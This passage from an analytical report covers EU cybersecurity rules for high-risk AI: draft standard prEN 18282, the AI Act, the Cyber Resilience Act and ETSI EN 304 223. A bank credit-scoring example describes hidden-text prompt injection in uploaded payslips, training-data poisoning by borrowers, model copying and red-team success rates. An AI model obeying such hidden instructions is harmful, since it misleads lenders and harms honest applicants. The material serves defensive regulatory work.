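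CEN-CENELEC intend the analysis to supply methods for the risk management process that Article 9 already requires, not to be a separate system. Article 9 covers harm to people, but the draft defines cybersecurity risk more widely, as a combination of the size of a loss or disruption and the probability of the incident. A note to the definition mentions harm to an organisation. A loan obtained with hidden text therefore counts as a cybersecurity risk even if only the bank loses money.

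Clause 10 sets out measures against the five problems named in Article 15 (data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws). It divides the measures for each problem by the article's five verbs (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), giving 25 categories over about 11 pages. "Detect" means to identify an attack or an attempt, and "control" means to limit, contain or manage the consequences over time, which partly clarifies the Act's odd phrase "control for".

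The draft's definitions also settle several points that the Act leaves open. A model flaw is a weakness in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits. Copying a model counts as a confidentiality attack, whether the attacker takes the file or rebuilds the model from its answers. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which Article 15 does not mention. Clause 10 ends with a short part on threats to generative models.

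Some of the definitions overlap, though. A payslip with hidden text is indirect prompt injection, but it also fits the definition of model evasion, which covers any attack that alters the system's correct behaviour on a specific input. It may also be data poisoning, since the draft extends that term beyond training data to data the system uses in operation. Clauses 10 and 11 arrange measures and tests by type of attack, so two providers could classify the same payslip differently and apply different measures to it.

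### The testing clause

Clause 11 covers verification and testing in about four pages, including life-cycle triggers, the events after which a provider should test. These triggers matter for any system that changes after release, because a test of a bank's model in January is weak evidence about the version retrained in April.

The clause then has separate parts for different kinds of test:

- poisoning resistance testing
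- adversarial testing, with parts on choosing the relevant attacks, on designing and running the tests, and on assumptions about the attacker's knowledge
- confidentiality testing
- testing for ways to exploit the model or algorithm
- composite and red-team testing.

Penetration tests do not appear among the headings, which is consistent with a standard that leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The part on attacker knowledge is the most useful addition to Article 15, because a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew.

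The last part of clause 11, "Acceptance criteria", must be short, because it starts on page 39, as do the parts on exploitation and red-team testing and the next clause. Judging by its heading and length, it could either set a numerical limit for every system or require each provider to choose its own limit in advance, as Article 9 already does.

Clause 12 requires documentation of the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use. A provider that claimed to follow the finished standard would therefore have to show its threat analysis, which Annex IV of the AI Act does not require. An inspector could reject the claim if the analysis were missing.

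The draft reaches level 3 on threat modelling in at least one respect, because its annex on AI-specific assets is normative and so forms part of the requirements. On testing, the headings show only level 2, though the full text of clause 11 may go further.

### The credit-scoring system, step by step

The bank can already follow the draft's sequence. All figures below are illustrative, and neither they nor the measures come from the draft.

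The bank first describes its situation. It receives 10,000 applications a quarter, retrains the scoring model every quarter and has an officer review every loan above €20,000. The supplier delivers the language model as a file, which the bank runs on its own servers. The draft calls long-term factors a system's environment and short-term factors its circumstances. The bank's dependence on one supplier is part of the environment. The rush before Christmas is a circumstance. Officers then have three minutes for a file that normally gets ten, and a fraudster could wait for that period.

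The bank can reuse the list of assets from its earlier threat model and add the weights of the language model, which are stored on its own servers. The draft's definition of configuration adds execution settings and the settings that connect a model to other software. An attacker who changed one of these settings could give the language model permission to edit credit files without changing the model itself.

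The bank then finds five vulnerabilities. The language model cannot reliably tell a document's content from an instruction. The scoring model learns from every repaid loan. The website shows applicants their exact score. The supplier's file can run code when it loads. The scoring model also treats a blank debt field as "no debts", which is a plain design mistake.

Each weakness leads to a threat, and the bank estimates the risk. It guesses that 50 applicants a quarter will upload hidden text, that 30 of them would succeed if nothing stopped them, and that each bad loan costs €6,000, so the expected loss is €180,000 a quarter. A ring of borrowers who poisoned the training data could take €2 million. If the chance of this is 5% a year, the expected loss is €25,000 a quarter, and hidden text looks like the more urgent problem. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is €200,000 a quarter, and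 poisoning looks more urgent. The bank has no good way to choose between 5% and 40%, because a successful ring would look like a group of customers who had run into financial trouble.

Poisoning can also hurt people outside the bank. After the ring disappears with the money, the next retraining may lower the scores of all honest applicants who share the ring's unusual combination of details. The bank therefore has to include this threat in its Article 9 process as well.

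One possible set of measures would fill the draft's grid as follows.

| Attack | Prevent | Detect | Respond | Resolve | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: borrowers repay small loans to mislead the scoring model | Use loans for training only after 12 months | Search for clusters of near-identical borrowers | Pause retraining | Remove the records and retrain | Limit how far one retraining can move a group's scores |
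| Model poisoning: the supplier's file contains malicious code | Accept only files with the supplier's digital signature | Load the file first on an isolated machine | Disconnect the model | Return to the previous version | Run the model without internet access |
| Evasion by prompt injection: a payslip contains hidden text | Turn the payslip into an image and read only visible text | Compare the income with payments into the account | Send the application to an officer | Correct the record and block the trick | Stop the model from editing credit files |
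| Confidentiality attack: a broker copies the scoring model | Show the decision but not the score | Flag long series of similar applications | Suspend the broker's account | Replace the copied model | Check by hand applicants just above the cut-off |
| Model flaw: a blank debt field improves the score | Reject incomplete forms | Count blank fields every week | Hold the affected applications | Correct the model | Cap loans that no officer has seen |

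A full grid can still contain weak measures. Turning payslips into images defeats white text on a white background, but not a line of tiny grey print at the foot of the page. A digital signature shows that the file came from the supplier, but doesn't protect against tampering with the model before the supplier signed it. Waiting 12 months before using a loan for training makes poisoning slower and more expensive, but it also means the model's scores will reflect a recession a year late. The bank gives up some accuracy for security by waiting, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both.

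The bank then plans its tests. To test poisoning resistance, testers add 40 invented borrowers to a copy of the training data, retrain the model and measure how much the estimated risk falls for applicants who resemble the invented borrowers. To test confidentiality, they send 1,000 applications, build a copy of the scoring model from the answers and count how often the copy agrees with the original on new cases. The bank has to choose the maximum acceptable agreement rate carefully. If it approves 75% of applicants, a model that approves everyone already agrees with the original 75% of the time, so a limit of 80% would be strict and one of 95% lax.

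Testers leave fields blank and enter absurd values to look for exploitable flaws. A red team has six weeks to try to get a loan for an invented person.

For prompt injection, testers upload 300 payslips with hidden instructions. In 60 cases, the language model records the wrong income. The comparison with the applicant's account catches 57 of these errors, and the other three lead to a wrong loan decision. The attack's success rate is 20% if the bank counts wrong incomes and 1% if it counts wrong decisions. The bank could set a limit of 1% and pass by counting wrong decisions. Even then, three successes in 300 are compatible with a true rate of about 2.6%.

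Next the testers learn that the bank compares incomes with account payments. They move money in a circle between their own accounts so that it looks like a salary, and 30 of the 300 applications now lead to a wrong decision. The unchanged system passed before but now clearly fails under the same limit, because the testers knew one more fact.

At this point the bank has made at least six decisions on which its result depends:

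- whether the officers' checks count as part of the system
- how likely each attack is
- how much loss it will accept
- how much the attacker knows
- what counts as a successful attack, and how many successes it allows
- whether a quarterly retraining triggers every test or only the one for poisoning.

The full text of clauses 5 to 12 may narrow some of these, but it can hardly remove the need to judge likelihood and acceptable loss, since the scope ties the required solutions to "the relevant circumstances and the risks".

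### Conventional security stays outside

The draft covers only security problems specific to AI. Providers must still meet conventional requirements for servers, networks and ordinary software, but CEN-CENELEC left these out of the draft. The normative references clause, which would list other standards that users must apply, is empty. An annex recommends including AI in the company's information security management, but it is informative, so it creates no requirement.

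A bank could therefore meet every requirement of the finished standard and still leave its upload server unpatched. Article 15 covers more than the standard, as its recital shows, so following the standard would only partly establish compliance.

Model theft belongs partly to each of the two fields. The draft classes copying the weights through direct access as a confidentiality attack, but the measures that best prevent it, such as strong staff logins and encrypted storage, are mostly conventional. If a provider divides the work between an AI team and an IT department, each may assume that the other is protecting the weights.

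The narrow scope makes sense because companies already have standards for conventional security, and repeating them in an AI standard would create a second version that could diverge from the first. The drawback is that the provider has to assemble the rest of its case from other sources.

### Objective criteria and substitute measures

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a goal related to a vulnerability. Because AI security techniques are still developing and are more mature for some kinds of system than for others, the introduction allows a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it can justify them in its technical documentation.

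Acceptance criteria can coexist with substitute measures if they specify results, but largely cannot if they specify techniques. Suppose the standard required the bank to separate instructions from data inside the language model. No known technique does this reliably, so the bank would use the allowance for substitute measures and compare incomes with account payments instead. The original criterion would no longer apply, and the bank's own justification would replace it. If the standard instead required that hidden text cause no more than a stated share of wrong decisions, the bank could use any technique it liked but would still have to pass the same test.

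The phrase "reasonably attainable" is also ambiguous. A technique may be unattainable because nobody has invented it, because the supplier refuses access to its model, or because it would cost more than the provider wants to spend. An outsider can easily check the first reason but not the last. The introduction does not specify which reasons count, though the full clauses may. Since the bank assesses its own system, nobody else has to read the justification before the system goes into use.

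The allowance addresses a real problem. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in a white paper on standards for the AI Act, name random behaviour and immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is hard to standardise. Randomness alone complicates a simple pass mark. If a hidden instruction works in one run out of ten, a single test of that payslip will miss it 90% of the time, and 20 repeated tests will all miss it 12% of the time (0.9^20). An objective criterion would therefore have to fix the number of runs as well as the number of failures permitted. To support a claim that the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, with the usual 95% confidence, the bank would need 299 independent attempts with no successful attack, or 473 with one.

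A standard for every high-risk use also has to cover very different systems. A single limit for credit scoring, exam marking and medical devices would be too loose for some and needlessly strict for others. Bisconti and Galisai point out that AI systems are usually components of larger systems of people and technology, and they argue for layered standards. Under that approach, a general standard could specify how providers must test and report, and sector standards could set the limits.

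prEN 18282 could keep its promise of objective criteria without a universal pass mark. It could require every provider to state the attacks, the attacker's knowledge, the number of attempts and the definition of success, and to apply the same test to a substitute measure as to the one it replaces. Two auditors would then at least agree on whether the bank had passed the test it set itself. They might still disagree about whether the test was hard enough. If the finished clauses let the provider change both the measure and the test, with only a written justification, "objective" will be the wrong word.

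### From the Commission's request to the enquiry

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline. In June 2025 the Commission updated the request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026. Work on the cybersecurity standard did not begin until 2 October 2024, 17 months after the request, according to the project page for DIN's *Artificial intelligence* standard on cybersecurity.

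In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC took emergency steps to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Every draft would still go through a public enquiry, in which national members comment and vote, but if the result was positive, the organisations could publish the standard without the usual formal vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the boards had also postponed new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were over.

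Skipping the formal vote saves time, but the organisations then leave the comments from the enquiry to the next version. The first edition, which the Commission would consider citing, could still contain unworkable acceptance criteria even if a national body noticed the problem in June 2026.

The enquiry on prEN 18282 opened on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. The Serbian standards institute's entry, ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), gives 6 July as the closing date, although Germany accepted comments until 15 July. The Lithuanian portal for CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) and the British portal for BSI's *BS EN 18282* showed no comments while the draft was open. Some people may still have objected, since BSI also accepts comments by email and national committees submit their own, but anyone outside the process has little public criticism of the full text to read.

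The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* still lists the enquiry as the current stage, shows no later vote and gives 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also listed the standard as under development in September 2026.

The Commission has cited one AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management. It sets requirements for the policies and procedures that providers must have under Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that the decision citing it was published in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. A provider that follows EN 18286 can claim a presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers, but well-run procedures do not show that a system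 resists attack, and no standard has yet been cited for Article 15.

EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long prEN 18282, the cybersecurity standard, may still take. The enquiry on EN 18286 ended on 22 January 2026, according to adamleonsmith's newsletter post *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN's record for *EN 18286* shows that a formal vote closed on 11 June, and the Commission cited the standard almost nine months after the enquiry ended. At the same pace, it would cite prEN 18282 around the end of March 2027, eight months before the duties for credit scoring and other Annex III systems begin. Skipping the formal vote could shorten the wait, and a negative enquiry result would lengthen it.

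The Commission also reviews each finished standard and publishes its reference only after a positive assessment, as it explained in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman. The inquiry also covered how open and inclusive the drafting is. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency from the organisations that write the standards. For prEN 18282 this is a practical concern, because people affected by a credit-scoring system have to buy the draft to find out how the bank should protect the system.

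A citation may cover only part of the standard. Under the European Commission's request, the presumption of conformity extends to the requirements covered by the cited standard "or parts thereof". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, an annex will map the standard's clauses to the Act's requirements, and prEN 18282 already has one.

Until the standard is cited, the bank can use the draft to organise its work and explain its choices, but it has to prove compliance with Article 15 without the presumption of conformity. The delay could cost providers of biometric systems more, because they would need a notified body without a cited standard or a Commission substitute.

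## When a secure product counts as a secure AI system: the Cyber Resilience Act

If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, the security work its maker does for that law can help show that the system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software on the EU market whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, which markets the product under its own name.

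### What the manufacturer must do

The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The written assessment must consider the product's purpose, its foreseeable use, the conditions of use (such as the environment it runs in or the assets to protect) and how long people will use it. It must also explain whether and how each of 13 security requirements applies. This resembles a threat model, but the manufacturer need not list attackers or their routes of attack, so the Act only partly reaches level 3 for threat modelling. The assessment must be in the technical documentation, so an inspector can object if it is missing. Under the AI Act, an inspector has no such basis for objecting to a missing threat model.

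Annex I contains the security requirements. Its first part covers the product and begins by requiring an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which is hardly more precise than Article 15. It then lists 13 requirements that apply where relevant to the product's risks. For example, the manufacturer must choose secure default settings, protect data and commands against unauthorised changes, and limit the damage an incident can do.

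The manufacturer must also release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Cyber Resilience Act, unlike the AI Act, defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively "under practical operational conditions". This is a demanding standard for a product built on a language model, because such models are known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. The manufacturer would have to show that the surrounding software stops an attacker from gaining anything that way. However, the requirement covers only vulnerabilities the manufacturer knows about, and a manufacturer that does little testing will know of few.

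The second part of Annex I covers the support period, which must last five years or more, except for products with a shorter expected life. During this period the manufacturer must keep a list of the product's software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and apply "effective and regular tests and reviews" of its security. The Act requires test reports in the documentation but does not specify the tests or the results a product must achieve, so it is at level 2 for testing.

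The Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act is not binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that authorities and notified bodies are likely to consult it. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, manufacturers must regularly check whether new threats call for new tests, rather than simply repeat the same ones at intervals. They also may not base the acceptable level of risk on their own risk tolerance or costs. If no available measure deals with a risk adequately, they may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose.

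The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and ENISA through a shared platform. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu points out that the platform does not yet record when the manufacturer learned of an exploited vulnerability, so manufacturers need their own records to show they met the deadline.

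The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report some attacks that the AI Act does not. For example, if the maker of a recruitment program has reliable evidence that applicants are using hidden text in CVs to get onto shortlists, it would probably have to send a warning within a day, even if nobody had suffered the serious harm that triggers reporting under the AI Act.

The remaining duties for manufacturers apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaching the main ones can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

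### The conditions for deemed compliance

The new Article 42(3) of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act. Such a system is "deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act:

- (a) the product meets the requirements in the first part of Annex I
- (b) the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the second part
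- (c) the EU declaration of conformity issued under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity protection that Article 15 requires.

The declaration of conformity is a signed statement in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for the product's compliance.

Article 42(3) of the AI Act changes little, because Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act has contained the same rule since 2024. In a recital to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the legislators say they repeated the rule to make it more visible and did not want to change how the two laws interact. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records that Article 42(3) began to apply on 2 August 2026. It has no practical effect yet, because neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor Annex I of the Cyber Resilience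 Act applies until December 2027.

The rule spares companies some duplicate work. A manufacturer can include the cybersecurity risk assessment in its AI Act risk assessment and needs only one set of technical documentation and one declaration for both laws. The Cyber Resilience Act also covers much of the conventional security that the draft standard prEN 18282 leaves out, such as access control and software updates.

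The AI Act's conformity assessment generally also covers the requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, so the maker of a recruitment program can assess its own product under both laws. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical, such as network management systems and firewalls, are an exception. Such a product may need an outside assessment of its cybersecurity even if it is a high-risk AI system that the provider could assess itself under the AI Act.

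### Could a provider skip AI-specific tests?

A provider that wanted to avoid testing for data poisoning or evasion might argue as follows.

1. Our high-risk system is a product within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act.
2. Annex I does not mention any attack specific to AI, so we can meet it with ordinary software tests.
3. A product that meets Annex I is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.
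4. Nothing else in the AI Act requires us to test security.
5. We therefore don't need any AI-specific security tests.

The first premise holds for only some high-risk systems, as the cases below show.

The second is right about the wording of Annex I but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The level of security must be appropriate to the risks, and under Recital 51 the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should take account of "AI specific vulnerabilities such as data poisoning or adversarial attacks". Although this is only a recital, a provider would struggle to convince an authority that "the risks" exclude those the legislators named. Tests that ignore the most likely attacks on a product are also hardly "effective". Neither the recital nor Annex I prescribes a particular AI test, so the provider still has some freedom. For example, a company that trained its model once, on data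 it controlled, might reasonably deal with poisoning by analysis alone.

The third premise leaves out condition (c), which requires the declaration to demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, so meeting Annex I is not enough. This condition is oddly circular because the provider must show that it has reached that level before it can be deemed to comply with Article 15.

The declaration requirement can be read in two ways. On a formal reading, the provider only has to add a sentence about Article 15 to its declaration. The Act's template supports this reading to some extent, since it requires the product's identity, a statement of conformity and any standards used, but not test results. On a substantive reading, the provider must base that sentence on evidence that the system withstands the attacks Article 15 covers.

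The substantive reading is more convincing. If one sentence were enough, condition (c) would add almost nothing to the other two. Recital 51 also limits deemed compliance to requirements that the declaration covers, so a declaration based only on conventional security would not show compliance with the AI-specific part of Article 15. Another recital in the Digital Omnibus lists vulnerability to third-party attacks among the risks "inherent to AI systems" that the AI Act addresses in addition to product laws. That recital refers to the laws in Annex I of the AI Act, which do not include the Cyber Resilience Act, so it supports this reading only indirectly. No court has ruled on the question.

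Harmonised standards could make the choice between these readings matter more. If a standard cited for the Cyber Resilience Act were written for ordinary software, a provider could use its presumption of conformity to satisfy conditions (a) and (b) on paper without considering AI attacks. Condition (c) would then be the only remaining obstacle.

The fourth premise is wrong because the deeming rule covers only the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements in place. This keeps the tests with noisy or faulty data, but not necessarily tests against an attacker, because Article 15 treats attacks as a cybersecurity matter. The provider must still run the tests required by Article 9 of the AI Act and, under Article 13, tell deployers the level of cybersecurity it has tested. A provider that had run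 no AI-specific tests could not honestly state a level of protection against AI-specific attacks.

The argument therefore fails, but a provider that accepted this could still test very little, because neither law specifies how many attacks to try or how many may succeed. The AI-specific tests in prEN 18282 would be natural evidence for condition (c), but neither law requires them.

### Four hard cases

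If an employer installs recruitment software on its own computers, the software is a product with digital elements and its maker can use the deeming rule. If the employer uses the software through a website, it is usually outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Orrick reports that, according to the guidance, the customer must receive the software in a form it can operate on its own side. The NIS 2 Directive, a separate EU law on network security, covers cloud services from medium-sized and larger companies.

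Many programs combine the two. The employer might install an app that sends each CV to a model on the maker's servers. The maker is responsible for that remote part too if the app could not perform one of its functions without it and the maker developed it or had it developed. Cloud services developed outside the maker's responsibility are excluded, so if the app sends CVs to another company's general-purpose model, the model that reads the hidden text may not be part of the product. Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, so a declaration covering only the app would not show that the system resists prompt injection.

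The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products supplied for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. The bank sells loans but doesn't supply its in-house credit-scoring software to others, so the software is outside the Act and the bank must prove compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

The answer is less clear if customers apply for loans through the bank's app. The law firm Lewis Silkin quotes the guidance as including apps among the standalone software that can be a product, and Noerr's *EU Commission sets out details of the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance has a separate part on banking apps. If the app offers instant loan decisions, it cannot provide them without the scoring model, which would make the model part of the product. The bank could reply that scoring is an internal system, like the HR and customer-management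 systems that the guidance excludes. Treating the model as part of the product seems the stronger view if the app gives instant decisions, but the bank's view seems stronger if the app only forwards documents to a loan officer.

The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to products covered by the EU's two regulations on medical devices, because those regulations have their own security requirements. The maker of an AI system that reads X-rays therefore cannot use the deeming rule. The Act does cover a fitness watch that is not a medical device.

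A research group that publishes an open-source pre-trained model and earns nothing from it is not supplying a product commercially, so it does not have a manufacturer's duties. A foundation or company that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may be an "open-source software steward". Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but the Act exempts them from fines.

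A company that builds the model into its recruitment program is responsible for the whole program and must exercise due diligence so that the model does not compromise the program's security. The recitals suggest checking whether a component has a CE marking (the manufacturer's sign of conformity), whether it receives regular updates and whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, or running further security tests. The first three checks do little to detect a poisoned model. A free model will usually have no CE marking, and a vulnerability database cannot list tampering that nobody has discovered, so the company has to rely on tests.

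It is also unclear whether a file of model weights is "software", which the Act defines as the part of a system that "consists of computer code". Weights are numbers, although the program that runs them is code. This matters most to a supplier that sells weights on their own, since a company that sells a complete recruitment program is responsible for it either way.

### Nine days in December 2027

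Article 15 of the AI Act will apply to credit scoring, recruitment and the other uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, nine days before the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act take effect. For software covered by both laws, the rules that apply depend on when the manufacturer first releases a version in the EU.

| First release | Article 15 of the AI Act | Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act | Deemed compliance |
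|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant design change | Only after a substantial modification | Not needed until Article 15 applies |
| 2 to 10 December 2027 | Applies | Only after a substantial modification | Probably unavailable |
| From 11 December 2027 | Applies | Applies | Available if the conditions are met |

Condition (c) requires a declaration issued under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the provisions on that declaration do not apply until 11 December. This is an obstacle for a company that releases software during the nine-day gap and argues that Article 42(3) already applies and that it has met Annex I voluntarily. The effect could outlast the gap. According to Orrick, later downloads of the same version do not count as new releases under the guidance, so a version released on 5 December would remain outside Annex I until its maker substantially modified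 it.

The gap matters little in practice. A provider could postpone its release by nine days or prove compliance with Article 15 directly, using much of the evidence that condition (c) would require anyway. AI in products under Annex I of the AI Act has no such gap, because its Article 15 duties begin in August 2028, almost eight months after the duties under the Cyber Resilience Act.

A release just before 2 December matters more, because it postpones both sets of requirements until the software changes enough. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a security update that reduces risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged is not a substantial modification, so the maker can fix security flaws in old software without having to meet Annex I. A new feature can be a substantial modification, and the recitals give the example of a new input element that needs checks on what users enter, which could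 describe a button for uploading CVs.

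## Baseline requirements and management systems: ETSI, the UK code and ISO

Companies that do not want to wait for the AI Act's cybersecurity standard can already use EN 304 223, a free 16-page European Standard that ETSI adopted on 8 December 2025. It sets baseline security requirements for all AI models and systems except those that academics build only for research and never deploy.

### From guidelines to a European Standard

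The standard began as non-binding advice. In November 2023 the UK's NCSC and the US agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. The edition from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) is aimed mainly at providers that build on a hosted model or access one through an external interface.

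The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned this advice into a code. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, open from May to August 2024, proposed a voluntary code of practice and later a global standard based on it. According to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), DSIT received 123 responses, and 80% of those who answered the question supported the plan. DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January, adding a thirteenth principle, on retiring models and data, to the original 12.

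DSIT took the code to ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published nearly the same provisions as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. National standards bodies considered the text for three months before it became EN 304 223. The UK code became a European Standard in about ten months, far less time than prEN 18282 has taken, probably because ETSI started with a complete text and hardly changed it.

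ETSI's April specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it, ranging from ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard on managing information security, to a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal company policy. Read literally, this required even a small firm to apply them all. The European Standard made an important change by listing the same 21 documents as background reading that conformance does not require. This removed an unreasonable requirement, but it also left the attack catalogues on the list, such as NIST's 2023 taxonomy, with no formal role.

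### Thirteen principles and three main roles

The standard arranges its principles in five phases.

| Phase | Principles | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Staff awareness; 2. Design for security; 3. Threats and risks; 4. Human responsibility | Give the AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems |
| Secure development | 5. Assets; 6. Infrastructure; 7. Supply chain; 8. Documentation; 9. Testing | Publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities |
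| Secure deployment | 10. Communication with users | Tell users how their data will be used and stored |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Updates; 12. Monitoring | Log system and user actions |
| Secure end of life | 13. Disposal | Delete data and configuration details securely when retiring a model |

ETSI (2025) counts 72 "trackable principles" under these 13 headings, which matches the standard's 72 numbered provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one requirement ("shall") and the other 23 contain only recommendations. All six provisions on the supply chain contain a requirement, but only two of the six on testing do.

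Most duties fall on three groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators maintain it or deploy it in their own infrastructure. Data custodians control who may use the data and are responsible for its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles. The bank from the earlier example develops its scoring model, operates both models and is the custodian of its loan records, while the supplier develops the language model.

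The division matters most when nobody can fix the underlying problem. If the supplier identifies a threat it cannot resolve, such as prompt injection, it must tell the bank so that the bank can include the threat in its own threat model. The bank must then inform its end-users, and ETSI recommends that it describe the risks in detail. End-users include the bank's loan officers, who need to know that a summary may be wrong, and consumers who use the system, which arguably covers applicants who upload documents. A detailed description would help a dishonest applicant, but the standard makes no exception for this.

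A further group, "affected entities", is oddly defined as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output, so it excludes a person refused a loan by such a decision. This has little effect, because the only provision that names the group merely recommends supporting its members during and after a security incident.

### What the verbs require

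In the UK code, Principle 3 deals with threats and Principle 9 with testing, but several related provisions appear elsewhere. The code uses the same verbs in all of them.

| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing threats | Analyse threats and manage security risks | Review the threat model regularly and cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference |
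| New or changed settings | Carry out threat modelling and risk management | |
| Testing before release | Developers test as part of a security assessment; operators test before deployment | Use independent testers with relevant skills |
| Leaks through the model's answers | | Check that users cannot reconstruct hidden parts of the model or its training data |
| Using a released model | Re-run evaluations | |
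| Major updates | | Test security again, as for a new model |

A bank that analysed stolen passwords and faulty servers but no AI-specific attacks would satisfy the first "shall" in Principle 3, because the principle only recommends covering AI-specific attacks. Principle 2 makes that omission harder to justify. It requires developers and operators to ensure that systems are designed to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", which is hard to do without considering those attacks.

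Two of the three attacks named in Principle 3 concern leaks of training data. One of these is membership inference, which means finding out whether a particular person's record was in that data. The list omits evasion and prompt injection, although ETSI's introduction gives indirect prompt injection as one reason AI needs special attention. The words "such as" leave the list open, so a competent team would add both.

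Principle 3 also requires operators to consider several factors when choosing controls, including the cost of implementation and "corporate risk tolerance". But the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act rules out both as a basis for setting the acceptable level of risk. A company that both sells and operates AI software in the EU could therefore follow the ETSI standard and still accept more risk than the Act allows.

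Principle 9 requires both developers and operators to test, but the standard does not specify a method, which attacks to try, how many attempts to make or what result is needed. Suppose the bank's testers upload ten payslips with hidden text, the system makes the wrong loan decision four times, and the bank puts it into service anyway. The bank has complied with the testing provisions, because it tested. An assessor could object that the system does not "withstand" attacks as Principle 2 requires, but could not cite a failure rate that the standard prohibits. Principle 2 cannot require every attack to fail, since ETSI accepts that some risk will remain.

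The provisions require the bank to model the threats again if it changes a setting. It must also repeat its checks on the data when it retrains the scoring model on a new quarter's loans, assuming that retraining counts as continuous learning. The provisions only recommend a new security test, and only for a "major" update. Poisoned loan records that pass the data checks could therefore alter the model without triggering any required security test.

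The mandatory part of the standard is at level 2 of the four-level scale for both threat modelling and testing. The recommendations only just reach level 3 for threat modelling, because they name a few attacks but do not call for a list of attackers, routes or measures.

### Why the testing provisions are so general

The UK's 2024 draft contained more detail on testing. Some respondents found it too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red-teaming. DSIT therefore reduced four provisions to two, the duty on operators to test and the recommendation to use independent testers. It also moved one provision on threat modelling into separate guidance and removed fixed time periods for staff training.

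The lack of a common framework was a good reason not to prescribe a red-teaming method, but a weaker reason not to require test records. If suppliers had to record the attacks they tried and the results, buyers could compare them, and suppliers could still choose how to test.

Of the 107 people and organisations that answered DSIT's question about the level of detail, 45% thought the draft detailed enough, 32% did not and 23% did not know. DSIT called the 45% a majority and also cited this support to defend the draft's general level of detail. Even among those who were satisfied, the most common comment was a request for more detail or guidance.

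There is also little evidence on cost. Of 65 organisations, 62% expected the code to have financial or other effects on them, but very few supplied figures. DSIT believes that good security costs less than a successful attack. This is plausible for a bank, but the consultation did not test it.

### Can anyone check compliance?

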